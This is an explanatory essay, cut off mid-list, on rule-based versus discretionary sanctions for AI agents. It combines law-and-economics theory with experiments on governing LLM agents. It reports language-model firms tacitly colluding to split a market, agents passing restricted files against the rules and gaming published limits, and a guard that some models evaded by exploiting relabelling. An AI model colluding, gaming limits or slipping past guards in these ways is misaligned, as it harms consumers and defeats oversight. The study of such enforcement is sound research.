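# Rule-based and discretionary enforcement of sanctions among AI agents and institutions

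## What it means to enforce by rule or by discretion

Rule-based and discretionary enforcement are two ways of deciding what happens when an AI agent, or an organisation that builds or runs AI systems, breaks a norm. Under rule-based enforcement, a rule stated in advance fixes both what triggers a penalty and what the penalty is. Under discretionary enforcement, a person, a public body or an AI model decides in each case whether to penalise and how severely. Lawyers have long argued over this choice, including for speed limits. It now arises for LLM agents, large language models that choose and carry out actions over many steps, because they can negotiate, trade and delegate work, and may misbehave when they do.

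A sanction is a cost, such as a warning, fine, suspension or exclusion, that an enforcer imposes on an agent or organisation because it broke a norm. A marketplace that slows every agent down on a busy afternoon makes them all worse off, but it isn't sanctioning them, because the slowdown isn't a response to a broken norm. Some researchers, including Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, also count rewards for compliance as sanctions. The narrower sense is more useful here because the dispute over rules and discretion is mostly about punishment.

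Suppose an online marketplace limits each AI agent to 100 requests an hour so that no agent crowds out the rest. One evening, a user needs a replacement part for a home oxygen machine, and their agent sends 130 requests within an hour to find a seller who can deliver that night. The marketplace must then respond to the violation or decide not to.

### Monitoring, adjudication and punishment

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci et al., 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents through outside institutions as well as through training. It separates three capabilities that such an institution needs. Monitoring detects departures from the norm, adjudication weighs the evidence to decide whether a violation occurred, and enforcement in the narrow sense imposes the penalty. Yan and colleagues divide these tasks in software in almost the same way, among a Detector, an Evaluator and an Executor. Their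 model also has a Controller, which checks whether past sanctions had any effect, and a Legislator, which revises the norms based on the record.

Discretion can enter at any of these stages, not only when a judge rules. Someone chooses whom to watch. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), earlier proposals for monitoring generally assumed monitors that see everything. Where that assumption fails, even a fully automatic penalty falls only on the agents that someone chose to observe. Someone then decides whether a detected breach warrants a case. Interpreting the norm can also require judgment. If 35 of the 130 requests were retries after the marketplace's own server timed out, then on one reading the agent made only 95 requests and stayed within the limit. Discretion can also enter in setting the penalty, carrying it out, and deciding when to lift a suspension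 or wipe a record.

A toy program in the paper by Yan and colleagues shows how hard it is to close all these gaps. The program obliges an agent called alice to reach a goal within three seconds. If alice fails, a sanction rule creates a fine, unless an emergency is on record for alice. Another norm then obliges an agent called bob to apply the fine within two seconds, and if bob does not, the program issues a sanction removing bob from the system. The penalties and the exception are all fixed in advance, but the program only checks whether an emergency is on record. Something has to record it, and if a moderator decides what counts as an emergency, the moderator has discretion over the facts, though not over the penalty.

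### Binding, deterministic and inspectable

Supporters of automatic sanctions usually want three properties at once. A sanction is binding if it takes effect whether or not the agent cooperates. It is deterministic if the same recorded inputs always give the same output. It is inspectable if those governed by the rule can read and check the rule before they act. Each property can occur without the other two, though it is easy to treat them as one.

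| Arrangement | Binding | Deterministic | Inspectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator suspends accounts on undisclosed grounds that shift from day to day | Yes | No | No |
| A script with a secret threshold flags every breach in a log that nobody acts on | No | Yes | No |
| A published request for "considerate use", which each moderator reads differently and nobody enforces | No | No | Yes |
| A secret filter automatically suspends agents | Yes | Yes | No |
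| A published limit with an automatic suspension | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some recent experiments separate these properties. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, had four agents share 100 units of computing capacity and submit one request each. Software reduced any request above 30 to 30. The agents could see this limit in one condition but not in the other, so the conditions differed only in inspectability. Among agents that needed less than 30, showing the limit raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when the instructions were to serve the agent's own principal, and from 2 to 16 out of 256 when they were to maximise everyone's welfare. Adding a short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both figures to zero. Publishing the limit therefore had a small and partly unwelcome effect of its own, since some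 agents treated it as a target. The game lasted one round and the limit reduced requests without punishing anyone, so the result is evidence about visibility but provides little evidence about sanctions themselves.

The evidence on norms that are inspectable but not binding is mixed. In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave simulated firms run by language models a written ban on collusion with no penalty behind it. The ban produced no reliable improvement over having no ban. X found nearly the opposite in a different setting, where an agent could pass a restricted file to an outside organisation against the rules. With no rule in the prompt, 46 of 384 episodes ended in a violation. A brief written rule reduced that to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero, although no software blocked anything in either condition.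 Agents can therefore obey a norm that is not binding. Most of the difference between the two results may come from what agents gave up by obeying. In the file-sharing task, the agent could ask for approval and receive a payoff of 9, against 10 for the forbidden route, whereas the firms stood to gain from collusion over repeated rounds.

Determinism guarantees only that the same recorded inputs produce the same decision, so a deterministic guard can still fail if the record is wrong. X also tested a software guard that checked each transfer against the file's current label. Ordinary operations such as relabelling could make that label permissive while the original restriction still applied. In 96 episodes built around this gap, the guard let 22 forbidden transfers through, 18 of them by a single model, DeepSeek V3.2. A guard that checked the original restriction let none through. Both guards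 were deterministic, but the first relied on a label that the agent could change. Neither this experiment nor the market study's comparison of written bans included an enforcer with discretion, so they distinguish the properties but don't show whether rule-based or discretionary enforcement works better.

### Rules and standards

The distinction between rules and standards concerns the norm itself. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a norm whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. "No more than 100 requests an hour" is a rule, while "Use the marketplace reasonably" is a standard, because nobody knows quite what it forbids until someone applies it.

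Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, treats rules and standards as ends of a spectrum. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who broke a 65 mph limit to get a sick friend to hospital, the limit is still a rule, though an impure one. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, it has in effect become a standard. Precedent can move a standard toward a rule. For example, once a court has decided that a flat without heating is not "habitable" and later courts automatically follow that decision, the habitability standard contains a rule. Exceptions alone do not turn a rule into a standard. "100 requests an hour, or 200 with a verified medical emergency" is just a more complicated rule, because an owner can still work out beforehand which limit applies.

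Rules are usually enforced by rule and standards by discretion, but not always. A moderator may waive a clear limit, and a platform may attach a fixed one-week suspension to a vague offense such as "abusive use".

The standard complaint against rules is that they punish some harmless conduct (over-inclusion) and miss some harmful conduct (under-inclusion). Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels at night, and a reveller who plays a stereo at 99 decibels beside a neighbour's open window. The ban is under-inclusive because it doesn't cover the reveller, who is also threshold gaming, which means staying just inside a published limit while doing the harm it was meant to prevent. His example of over-inclusion is a rule that makes a manufacturer fit a safety device that the product's design has already made redundant. In the marketplace, 130 requests at a quiet hour would break the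 limit but might slow nobody down. An owner who runs ten agents at 100 requests each during the evening peak could clog the site without breaking any rule.

Penalties can also fit the violation poorly. Pierucci and colleagues describe a scheme in which an agent is either active or suspended, so a minor pricing anomaly can bring the same suspension as systematic market manipulation. They expect this could deter cautious agents from legitimate competition, while aggressive ones accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. The usual remedy is graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated violations. Pierucci and colleagues set out the steps in a governance graph, a published map of agents' standings and the triggers that move agents between them. But the designer of a four-step version must set at least eighteen parameters, compared with about three for the two-state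 scheme.

Standards avoid these misfits only if someone applies them well, and Korobkin gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. People tend to read ambiguous norms in their own favour, so the owner of an agent that overuses a resource will sincerely think its use reasonable. Adjudicators who know that things went wrong tend to overrate how foreseeable the trouble was, which inclines them to punish too much. Mistakes in applying a rule are also easier to spot and correct on appeal than mistakes in applying a standard. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, which favours rules where similar cases come up constantly. Rate limits plausibly fit that description, but breaches involving medical emergencies do not.

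### The 130 requests under each regime

Suppose the marketplace uses a fixed rule. Software counts requests at the end of each hour, and any agent that sent more than 100 loses access for 24 hours. The oxygen agent exceeded the limit, so it is suspended until the next evening. Its owner could have predicted this, and might well have decided that the part was worth a day's suspension. But an agent that sent 130 requests to copy a competitor's prices gets the same suspension, and if the seller of the oxygen part has a question the next morning, the oxygen agent cannot answer it.

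Under free discretion, a moderator may choose any response from no action to permanent exclusion. A careful moderator might read the log, see what the agent was looking for and close the case, while another, working through a queue just after the site has crashed, might exclude the agent permanently. The owner cannot know which moderator will get the file. An emergency can now affect the outcome if the moderator takes it into account, but agents also gain a reason to claim false emergencies.

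Structured discretion is case-by-case judgment within published factors, ranges or caps. Multi-factor legal tests are similar. Korobkin cites *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the court listed six characteristics that bear on whether a contract clause excusing negligence offends public policy. Because the court did not fix their weights, he still places the test on the standard side of the spectrum between rules and standards. The marketplace could publish its own factors, such as the size of the overrun, the harm to other users, the reason for it and the agent's history, and limit the moderator to penalties between a warning and a 24-hour suspension. A first breach of 30 requests, with a documented emergency and no harm to anyone, would probably earn a warning. The owner cannot be sure of that, but knows the penalty cannot exceed a 24-hour suspension. Much of the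 gain over free discretion comes from this cap, which limits the penalty even if the moderator weighs the factors badly.

### Blocking the act instead of punishing it

The marketplace could also refuse the 101st request. Researchers on multi-agent systems call this regimentation, which makes a violation impossible instead of sanctioning it afterwards. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes that regimentation reduces agents' autonomy. Under a sanction, an agent can still break the norm and accept the penalty, as the oxygen agent's owner might want. If the marketplace blocks the request, there is no violation to excuse, and nobody hears about the emergency unless agents have a way to ask for more requests beforehand. Regimenting all actions is also often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*.

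An agent may still finish its task after a guard blocks an action. In the file-sharing experiment, X found that the guard relying on the original restriction stopped forbidden attempts in 51 of 384 episodes, and that the agent then finished the task by a permitted route in 44 of those 51. The guard returned control to the agent after each refusal, and the task offered other routes, but a user who needs the 101st seller may have no other route.

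### Who sanctions whom

In some systems, agents sanction other agents. Yan and colleagues model a laboratory yoghurt plant in which the agent running a filling station orders a valve agent to start a cleaning procedure after three consecutive violations. After five, the agent in charge of the plant stops sending orders to that station. These agents punish other agents at fixed thresholds, so peer punishment does not have to be discretionary. More often, a platform sanctions the agents that use it, as the marketplace does. Public bodies sanction AI developers, for instance with fines.

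How far existing evidence on sanctions applies depends on who is being sanctioned. Pierucci and colleagues argue that human institutions rely on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation as well as on formal penalties, and that AI systems may have no reliable counterpart to these. If they are right, evidence from punishing people and firms is a better guide to sanctioning developers than to sanctioning agents. A sanction on an agent may also harm someone else. When the marketplace suspends the oxygen agent, the user waiting for the part loses out.

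### Four criteria

Predictability is how well an agent or its owner can tell, before acting, whether an act will bring a sanction and how heavy it will be. Deterrence is how much the prospect of a sanction reduces the harm that the norm exists to prevent. A fall in recorded violations alone does not show that this harm has fallen. Fairness in complex cases is whether penalties reflect only the relevant differences between cases, and all of them, when the outcome depends on facts that a simple rule leaves out. Flexibility is how well enforcement can handle circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the norm, without the norm being rewritten first.

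## What theory predicts about deterrence, commitment and gaming

Economists and legal scholars have compared rules with discretion for decades, mostly with people, firms and governments in mind. Their models help identify which facts the effect of each approach on an AI agent would depend on, and some of the usual conclusions reverse when those facts change. The models do not measure how strong the effects would be.

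### When a sanction deters

Suppose an agent can gain Δπ by breaking a norm. If it does, the enforcer imposes a sanction worth S with probability p. The agent ends up with Δπ − S if the sanction comes and with the whole of Δπ if it does not, so on average it gains

p(Δπ − S) + (1 − p)Δπ = Δπ − pS.

An agent that cares only about this average, which economists call risk-neutral, has no reason to break the norm when

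pS ≥ Δπ.

The sanction multiplied by its probability must at least equal the gain. This assumes that the agent keeps the gain after the sanction, as the oxygen agent would, since nobody can take back its search results. If the enforcer can also confiscate the gain, the condition is only p(S + Δπ) ≥ Δπ.

*Institutional AI*, the framework paper by Pierucci and colleagues, uses the simpler condition that S must exceed the largest gain any agent could make by deviating. Its payoff function subtracts the sanction whenever an agent deviates, which amounts to setting p at 1. The paper lists monitoring among an institution's requirements, but its formula leaves out the chance that monitoring fails. With a gain of 100, a sanction of 110 passes this test. If monitoring catches only half of all violations, the expected sanction is 55 and an agent still gains by violating. The enforcer would need a sanction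 of at least 200, or 1,000 if monitoring catches one violation in ten.

Wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence too. If an agent that complies is still sanctioned with probability q, its expected sanction is qS, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q)S ≥ Δπ. With a p of 0.5, a sanction of 220 deters a violation worth 100 if compliant agents are never sanctioned. If one compliant agent in ten is suspended anyway, the difference in expected sanctions falls from 110 to 88, which is too small to deter the violation. Both rule-based and discretionary enforcement can produce these errors. Software may count retries that the marketplace's own server caused, and a moderator may suspend agents indiscriminately after a crash.

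Here, p is the probability that monitoring detects a violation multiplied by the probability that the enforcer then acts. An automatic rule makes the second probability 1, while a moderator who waives a third of detected violations makes it two-thirds. Neither changes how many violations go undetected, so agents can know p only if the marketplace publishes its detection rate as well as its rule.

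The general version of this reasoning comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. A person offends, on this account, if the expected utility of offending exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, including any satisfaction it brings, f is the punishment converted into money, and U translates income into utility. If utility rises in proportion to income, the expression reduces to Y − pf, which matches the average gain above.

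Becker also considered the special case in *Institutional AI*, where deterrence is the only aim. Society could then push p close to 1, set the punishment above the gain, and reduce offences almost at will. Because catching and punishing offenders is expensive, he looked instead for the policy that minimises the sum of the harm from offences and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. The cost of punishment depends on its form. A fine costs society little beyond collection, since somebody receives the money, whereas prison imposes costs on other people as well as the prisoner. The same is true in the marketplace, where a fine would move money from the oxygen agent's owner to someone else, but a suspension leaves a user without a part.

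If offenders are risk-neutral, Becker's reasoning implies that halving p and doubling f leaves deterrence unchanged and saves on policing. The cheapest policy is then to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. For a violation worth 100, the marketplace could check one agent in a thousand and fine violators 100,000. But many owners could not pay, and a single mistaken fine might ruin one of them. Any limit on what an agent can lose therefore sets a minimum for p. If the marketplace can take at most a deposit of 500, it must sanction at least one violation in five to deter a gain of 100.

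### When agents have to guess

If a violation is worth 100 to a risk-neutral agent and the sanction is 220, the agent gains by violating when p, the probability of being sanctioned, is below about 0.45. If p is 0.5 and everyone knows it, the expected sanction is 110 and the agent complies. Under discretion, p may also be 0.5, but agents have to guess it. An agent that guesses 0.3 expects to lose 66 and violates, while one that guesses 0.7 expects to lose 154 and complies.

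That example favours a known probability only because the expected sanction is large enough to deter. If the true p is 0.4, an agent that knows p expects to lose 88 and breaks the norm, but some agents that have to guess p will overestimate it and comply.

| True p | Agents know p | Half guess 0.2 too low, half 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Expected sanction 110: all comply | Expected sanctions 66 and 154: half comply |
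| 0.4 | Expected sanction 88: all violate | Expected sanctions 44 and 132: half comply |

An enforcer benefits from making its sanctions known if they are strong enough to deter violations. If they are too weak, it has a reason to keep agents uncertain about them. The benefit of that uncertainty may not last, because the agents' owners can share information and correct their estimates.

Disagreement among agents has different effects from doubt within one agent. An agent that maximises expected utility and thinks p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 should behave exactly as if p were 0.5, even if it dislikes risk, because its expected utility depends only on the average probability.

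Risk aversion matters when the size of the sanction is uncertain. Consider an agent with 400 units of wealth whose utility is the square root of its wealth, so a loss lowers its utility by more than an equal gain raises it. Complying gives it a utility of 20. Violating the norm gains it 100 units, but it knows that the probability of a sanction, p, is 0.4. With a fixed sanction of 220, violating gives an expected utility of about 20.1, so the agent violates. Now suppose a moderator instead imposes either 40 or 400 with equal chance. Violating then gives about 19.7, so the agent complies. Discretion deters the violation here even though the sanction's probability and its average size of 220 are unchanged.

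An unpredictable penalty deters agents that enjoy risk less than a fixed penalty with the same average, and Becker thought that many offenders enjoy risk. People with judicial experience commonly say that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. In Becker's model, this is true only of people who like risk, while people who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in severity than to an equal increase in certainty. He cited studies of seven felonies across American states, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. If he read them correctly, these offenders tended to like risk.

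An agent may also dislike ambiguity, meaning doubt about the probability itself. In one common model, a decision-maker who considers a range of probabilities plans for the worst of them. An agent that thinks p lies between 0.2 and 0.6 acts as if it were 0.6, expects to lose 132, and complies, although a known p of 0.4 would not have deterred it. An agent that plans for the best case expects to lose 44 and breaks the norm. Laboratory experiments have tested uncertain penalties on people, but an LLM agent need not share people's attitudes, and its own may vary with the model and the owner's instructions. An owner who runs thousands of agents can also average out the losses and so be nearly risk-neutral, however cautious each agent seems.

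### The temptation to forgive

Under discretion the enforcer chooses whether to punish after the violation has happened. By then, punishing can no longer prevent that violation.

Suppose an agent can gain 100 by violating a marketplace's norm, which harms other users by 150. Violations are always detected, and a suspension would cost the agent 220 and the marketplace 30 in complaints and lost fees. An agent that expects to be suspended will therefore comply. But once the agent has violated the norm, the 150 is lost whether or not the marketplace suspends it. Suspension would raise the total loss to 180, so a marketplace that does what is best from that point on will forgive the agent. The agent can predict this, so it violates the norm and the 150 is lost. If the marketplace had no power to waive the suspension, the agent would comply and there would be no loss.

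*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes this argument about economic policy. One example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. If people knew the government would never put up dams and levees there, they wouldn't build. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be sensible. So unless a law forbids building, people build houses and army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same difficulty, because once an invention exists, society would do better to let everyone use it freely. Few would recommend that policy, since inventors would expect it and have less reason to invent.

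Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the outset is no longer best after others have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott define a policy as consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. In their two-period version, first-period behaviour depends on the policy people expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose takes that behaviour as given, and so ignores how the expected policy affected it. The result is worse than the best plan unless the expected policy had no effect on earlier behaviour or that behaviour did not matter to the goal. Neither exception applies to sanctions that deter, since their purpose is to change earlier behaviour that matters.

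According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion had until 1977 seemed at least as good as any rule, because an official with discretion could always adopt the policy the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott's article of that year strengthened the case for rules considerably. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize treats the time-consistency problem as the article's key insight. The problem arises even when officials are well informed and have the right goals. In the article's model of inflation, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. A government that decides afresh each period is tempted to cause such a surprise, but people anticipate it, so inflation ends up higher and unemployment no lower.

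However, an enforcer who meets many agents has a reason to resist the temptation. If other owners can see that the marketplace suspended one agent, the suspension may deter the next violation even though it came too late to prevent the last one. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence (1995)* makes a related objection, arguing that a central bank without any binding commitment can still decline to exploit the public's expectations without giving up flexibility. If the marketplace kept suspensions secret, it would lose this reason to punish, because other owners cannot learn from a suspension they never hear about.

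An enforcer can also be tempted to punish too severely. For example, a marketplace that keeps the fines it collects may punish doubtful cases because it profits from each fine. The argument for commitment still applies, but in this case agents need assurance against harsh treatment, which the published cap in a system of structured discretion can provide.

A harder objection is that whoever wrote an automatic suspension can usually rewrite it, or switch it off when an important customer complains. *Two Fallacies* says that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency, since a government that wants the bank to break its word can change the contract. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* proves a version of this in a model where a government delegates monetary policy to an independent bank.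 The best form of delegation itself requires commitment, and making it costly to reappoint the central banker solves the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the contract.

That result belongs to a particular model of monetary policy, and smaller obstacles to changing a rule may be enough elsewhere. In the marketplace example, forgiving a violation saves 30, so the marketplace will not rewrite the rule if doing so costs more than 30. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. They also preferred simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. For a 24-hour suspension, a week's notice of any change would be enough, because the suspension would end before the new rule began.

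The same notice period would prevent the marketplace from helping the oxygen agent, unless the marketplace had already written an exception for documented medical emergencies. Forgiveness under such an exception does not tempt other agents to violate, as long as they cannot fake the documents. The commitment argument is therefore a reason to limit unannounced forgiveness, and it is compatible with any announced exception the designer can foresee and check.

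### When to write the norm in advance

Foreseeing exceptions takes work, and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* considers when to do it. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so the better choice depends mainly on how often the norm will govern the same kind of conduct. The work of applying a standard falls on adjudicators and on anyone who wants to predict their decisions.

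Let F be the extra cost of drafting the rule, n the number of times someone has to apply the norm or work out what it requires, and c the amount the rule saves each time. The rule is cheaper when nc > F. If drafting costs an extra 5,000 and each use saves 20, the rule breaks even at 250 uses. Every time an owner checks whether a plan is allowed counts as a use, even if no moderator sees the case, so a detailed rule can be worth drafting for a norm that causes few disputes.

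The count should include only similar occasions. Negligence law governs very many accidents, but many involve an unusual combination of facts, and a rule written for one combination might never apply again. For the same reason, leaving "genuine emergency" to a moderator may be less work for the marketplace than defining it.

Kaplow's argument also applies to deterrence, because people can only adjust to a norm they understand. If it is cheap to find out what a rule requires, more people will do so and act accordingly. Under a standard, some will decide that advice isn't worth its price and guess, with the mixed results described above.

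He also warned against comparing a simple rule with a complex standard, because a fair comparison requires both to take account of the same facts. Critics who call rules over-inclusive often compare a crude rule, such as a single limit for everyone, with a judge who considers everything. But a rule can contain many distinctions, most of which a judge applying a standard could ignore.

Language models may change the costs of both rules and vague norms. If a model lowers the cost of applying a vague norm so much that a rule saves only 2 on each occasion instead of 20, the rule in the example breaks even only after 2,500 occasions. Language models might also lower the cost of drafting rules. A low-cost adjudicator reduces the owner's costs only if the owner can predict its decisions or get a binding answer from it before acting.

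### Gaming a published limit

An exact limit is easy to understand, so agents can easily go right up to it without crossing it. Under a limit of 100 requests an hour, p may be close to 1 for the 101st request, but it is zero for the first hundred. No sanction, however large, will deter harm that agents do within the limit. A heavier sanction only gives an agent more reason to stop at exactly 100, and an owner who runs ten agents at 100 requests each still faces no sanction.

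One remedy for gaming is to leave agents unsure what will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, give examples from law schools and courts. *U.S. News* ranks American law schools by a published formula, and some schools have cut full-time places to raise their median admission scores or created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Courts often prefer vague standards, and one view is that they do so because such standards leave less room for these tactics. Ederer and colleagues model when the benefits of this kind of opacity outweigh its drawbacks.

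Ederer and colleagues model a principal who pays an agent to work on two tasks and wants balanced effort. The agent finds one task easier, effort on the other is λ times as burdensome at the margin, and only the agent knows which is which. Pay rises linearly with measured performance on each task. If the principal publishes the weights, the agent neglects whichever task is poorly paid relative to its difficulty. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of these transparent linear contracts can induce both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. To get balanced effort from an agent who finds task 2 hard, the principal must pay λ times as much for task 2. An agent who finds task 2 easy would then choose that contract and work only on task 2.

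The alternative is a lottery. The principal commits to two pay schedules with equal probability, and the agent must choose its effort before learning which one applies. One schedule pays β for each unit of performance on task 1 and kβ on task 2, and the other reverses these rates. An agent who dislikes risk will spread its effort, in case the task it would rather do turns out to be the badly paid one. When the agent works on both tasks, the difference between its two levels of effort is

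ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures its aversion to risk. With λ at 1.2, β at 2 and r at 0.5, the difference is about 1.12 when k is 0.5, 0.18 when k is 0, and 0.04 when k is −0.5. The more the two schedules differ, the more evenly the agent works.

Under an opaque contract, the principal must compensate a risk-averse agent for the added uncertainty. A transparent contract does better if the principal already knows which task the agent finds easier, or if the agent finds both equally easy and the errors in measuring them are not perfectly correlated. It also does better if the agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for one task. When the principal cares enough about balance, the opaque contract beats every transparent linear contract if the agent's hidden preference is slight,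 if the agent is very risk-averse and the performance measures contain little noise, or if the measurement errors are so small or so closely correlated that rewarding both tasks does little to reduce risk.

The lottery's advantage depends on the restriction to linear contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that some transparent contract would outperform the lottery if the principal could write arbitrarily complex ones, but they set such contracts aside because people would find them hard to describe and understand. Software agents may have less trouble than human employees with a complicated schedule, which weakens the case for opacity in a marketplace of AI agents.

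Their lottery is also closer to a rule than to discretion, since the agent knows both schedules and the odds, and nobody judges the case. The marketplace could imitate it by announcing that a random draw each evening will decide whether it penalises agents for their hourly totals or owners for their agents' combined load. The owner with ten agents would then risk a penalty. Ederer and colleagues report that a principal who picks the weights afterwards, at its own discretion, produces a similar balancing effect. In that version too, the benefit comes from the agent's uncertainty about the weights, so a moderator whose habits every owner has learned would not provide it.

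The result may not carry over to sanctions for two further reasons. The model is about pay, and its principal must make the job attractive enough for the agent to accept. A marketplace that adds random penalties without compensating for them might drive away careful owners along with those who game the rules. The mechanism also depends on aversion to risk. An owner with a large fleet of agents can average penalties across all of them and so has little reason to insure against the draw.

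### Do penalties move AI agents at all?

All of these models assume that the agent considers the possible penalty when deciding what to do. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the usual tools of incentive design, monitoring and enforcement might be ineffective for AI agents, which operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

Fines and reputation show the difficulty. A fine hurts a person because it leaves less money for other things, and a bad reputation costs a trader future business. An LLM agent has no household to support. It may care about a balance or a rating only because its training or its instructions make it do so. To allow for this, multiply the sanction by a number θ that stands for the weight the agent gives it. The deterrence condition becomes

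pθS ≥ Δπ.

If θ is 0.25, a sanction of 220 that is imposed half the time counts as 27.5, which is less than a gain of 100. If θ is zero, no sanction is large enough to deter.

*Institutional AI* claims that a well-designed institution makes compliance the best choice whatever the agent's internal preferences. Its formula supports a somewhat weaker claim, because it subtracts the sanction directly from the agent's payoff and so assumes that the agent minds being fined or suspended. The paper also warns that capable models may acquire goals that their developers neither intended nor detected. If so, an institution may not know how much such an agent would gain from a violation, and so cannot be sure that its sanction exceeds the gain.

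Many agents start each run with no record of earlier ones, and an agent with no record of its suspension will behave as it did before. Deterrence does not require memory, though, since the condition depends only on what the agent believes about p and S when it decides. An agent can form those beliefs in each run by reading a published rule. Discretion gives an agent without memory less information, because an enforcer's habits show up only in past cases. The owner or the marketplace would have to supply a record of those cases.

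Graduated sanctions have the same problem. The marketplace's records may show that an agent is on its third warning, but unless someone tells the agent, the threat of a heavier penalty cannot affect its next decision. Putting the agent's current standing into its instructions would be an easy remedy.

Penalties could also work through training, if the developer feeds them back as negative rewards. An agent trained this way responds only to penalties it has experienced, and it may never experience rare ones. If a violation brings a sanction one time in a hundred, an agent that commits 100 violations has about a 37% chance of never receiving one. Replacing frequent penalties with rarer, proportionally harsher ones, as in Becker's analysis, makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent that knows the odds, but it could fail badly with an agent that has to discover them. Such an agent would learn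 more reliably from frequent, modest penalties.

Sanctions on an agent often fall on its owner. An owner who loses money will rewrite the agent's instructions or replace it, so the deterrence condition applies to the owner's gains and losses, whatever the agent cares about. This works only if the owner cannot cheaply avoid the sanction. If a suspended agent can return under a new account that costs 15, a suspension meant to cost the owner 220 costs only about 15, and even certain detection will not deter a violation worth 100. The marketplace would need to tie accounts to identifiable owners or take a deposit that the owner cannot recover by opening a new account. Kolt similarly argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and establish liability for them.

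Automatic enforcement has the advantage of speed. Suppose an agent gains 100 from each violation and the penalty is a single sanction of 220. Software that checks every action can respond after the first violation, when the agent has gained 100. If a moderator needs an hour to open the file and the agent breaks the norm fifty times in that hour, it gains 5,000, far more than the sanction takes away. A penalty that grows with the number of violations could in theory exceed the gain again, but it may soon be more than the owner can pay.

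Experiments are needed to determine whether LLM agents respond to penalties. In X's file-sharing experiment, a detailed written rule eliminated violations even though breaking it carried no penalty. If researchers introduce a rule and a sanction together and violations fall, the rule's wording alone might therefore be the cause. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they would have to keep the wording fixed and vary the sanction's size or probability. Agents that follow the deterrence condition should then start complying near the point where pS reaches Δπ, whereas agents that only obey instructions should behave the same on either side of it.

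## An experiment with published automatic sanctions in a market of AI agents

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put language models in charge of competing firms in a simulated market and had software penalise firms that appeared to divide the market between them. The penalties followed a governance graph of the kind Pierucci and colleagues propose. The experiment compared this scheme with a written ban and with no governance.

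### Two firms and two products

In each run, two firms sell the same two products, A and B, and a language model makes each firm's decisions. Every round, the models choose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units per firm. The price of a product falls as its total supply rises. Economists call this setup Cournot competition. The models are told to maximise long-run profit. They cannot communicate, but they see the prices, quantities, market shares and profits of the past 30 rounds and keep notes from one round to the next.

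The experiment uses the same market as an earlier study by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which each product's price is $100 minus half the number of units of it on sale. Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, each firm produces about 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

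Both firms can earn more by dividing the market. If Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, and Firm 2 does the reverse, each has a monopoly. Prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800, which is $356 more than at the Nash equilibrium. Either firm could gain another $200 in the short run by selling 20 units of the other's product, so the division lasts only while neither does this. When firms divide a market without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Buyers pay the same prices as they would if the firms had secretly agreed. Lin and colleagues reported that firms run by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market in all ten runs with these costs, without being told to.

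### The three regimes

Under the first regime, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call Ungoverned, the firms received only the market information and the instruction to maximise profit.

The Constitutional regime added a fixed notice to each firm's prompt. It prohibited firms from coordinating output, from specialising in one product while leaving the other to a competitor, and from restricting output to raise prices. It also warned that someone might monitor their decisions, but there was no penalty for ignoring it. (The name has nothing to do with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses to train models.)

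The Institutional regime replaced that text with a notice, updated every round, of the firm's current standing. Software could fine a firm or suspend it. The software set a suspended firm's production to zero but did not otherwise change the quantities firms chose.

### From evidence to penalty

At the start of each Institutional run, the software issues a manifest, a machine-readable file that contains the governance graph, the schedule of fines, the conditions for recovery and the procedure that selects a response to each kind of evidence. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies the exact version in force. Every later action goes into a log that allows additions but no deletions, so an auditor can replay a case and check it against the manifest.

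A detector, which the paper calls the Oracle, then examines the market's public record each round. It is ordinary code with fixed thresholds and makes no use of a language model. It looks for four signs of collusion:

- both firms change their quantities sharply in the same direction in one round
- the firms' quantities stay unusually close to each other for several rounds
- one firm dominates the sales of a product
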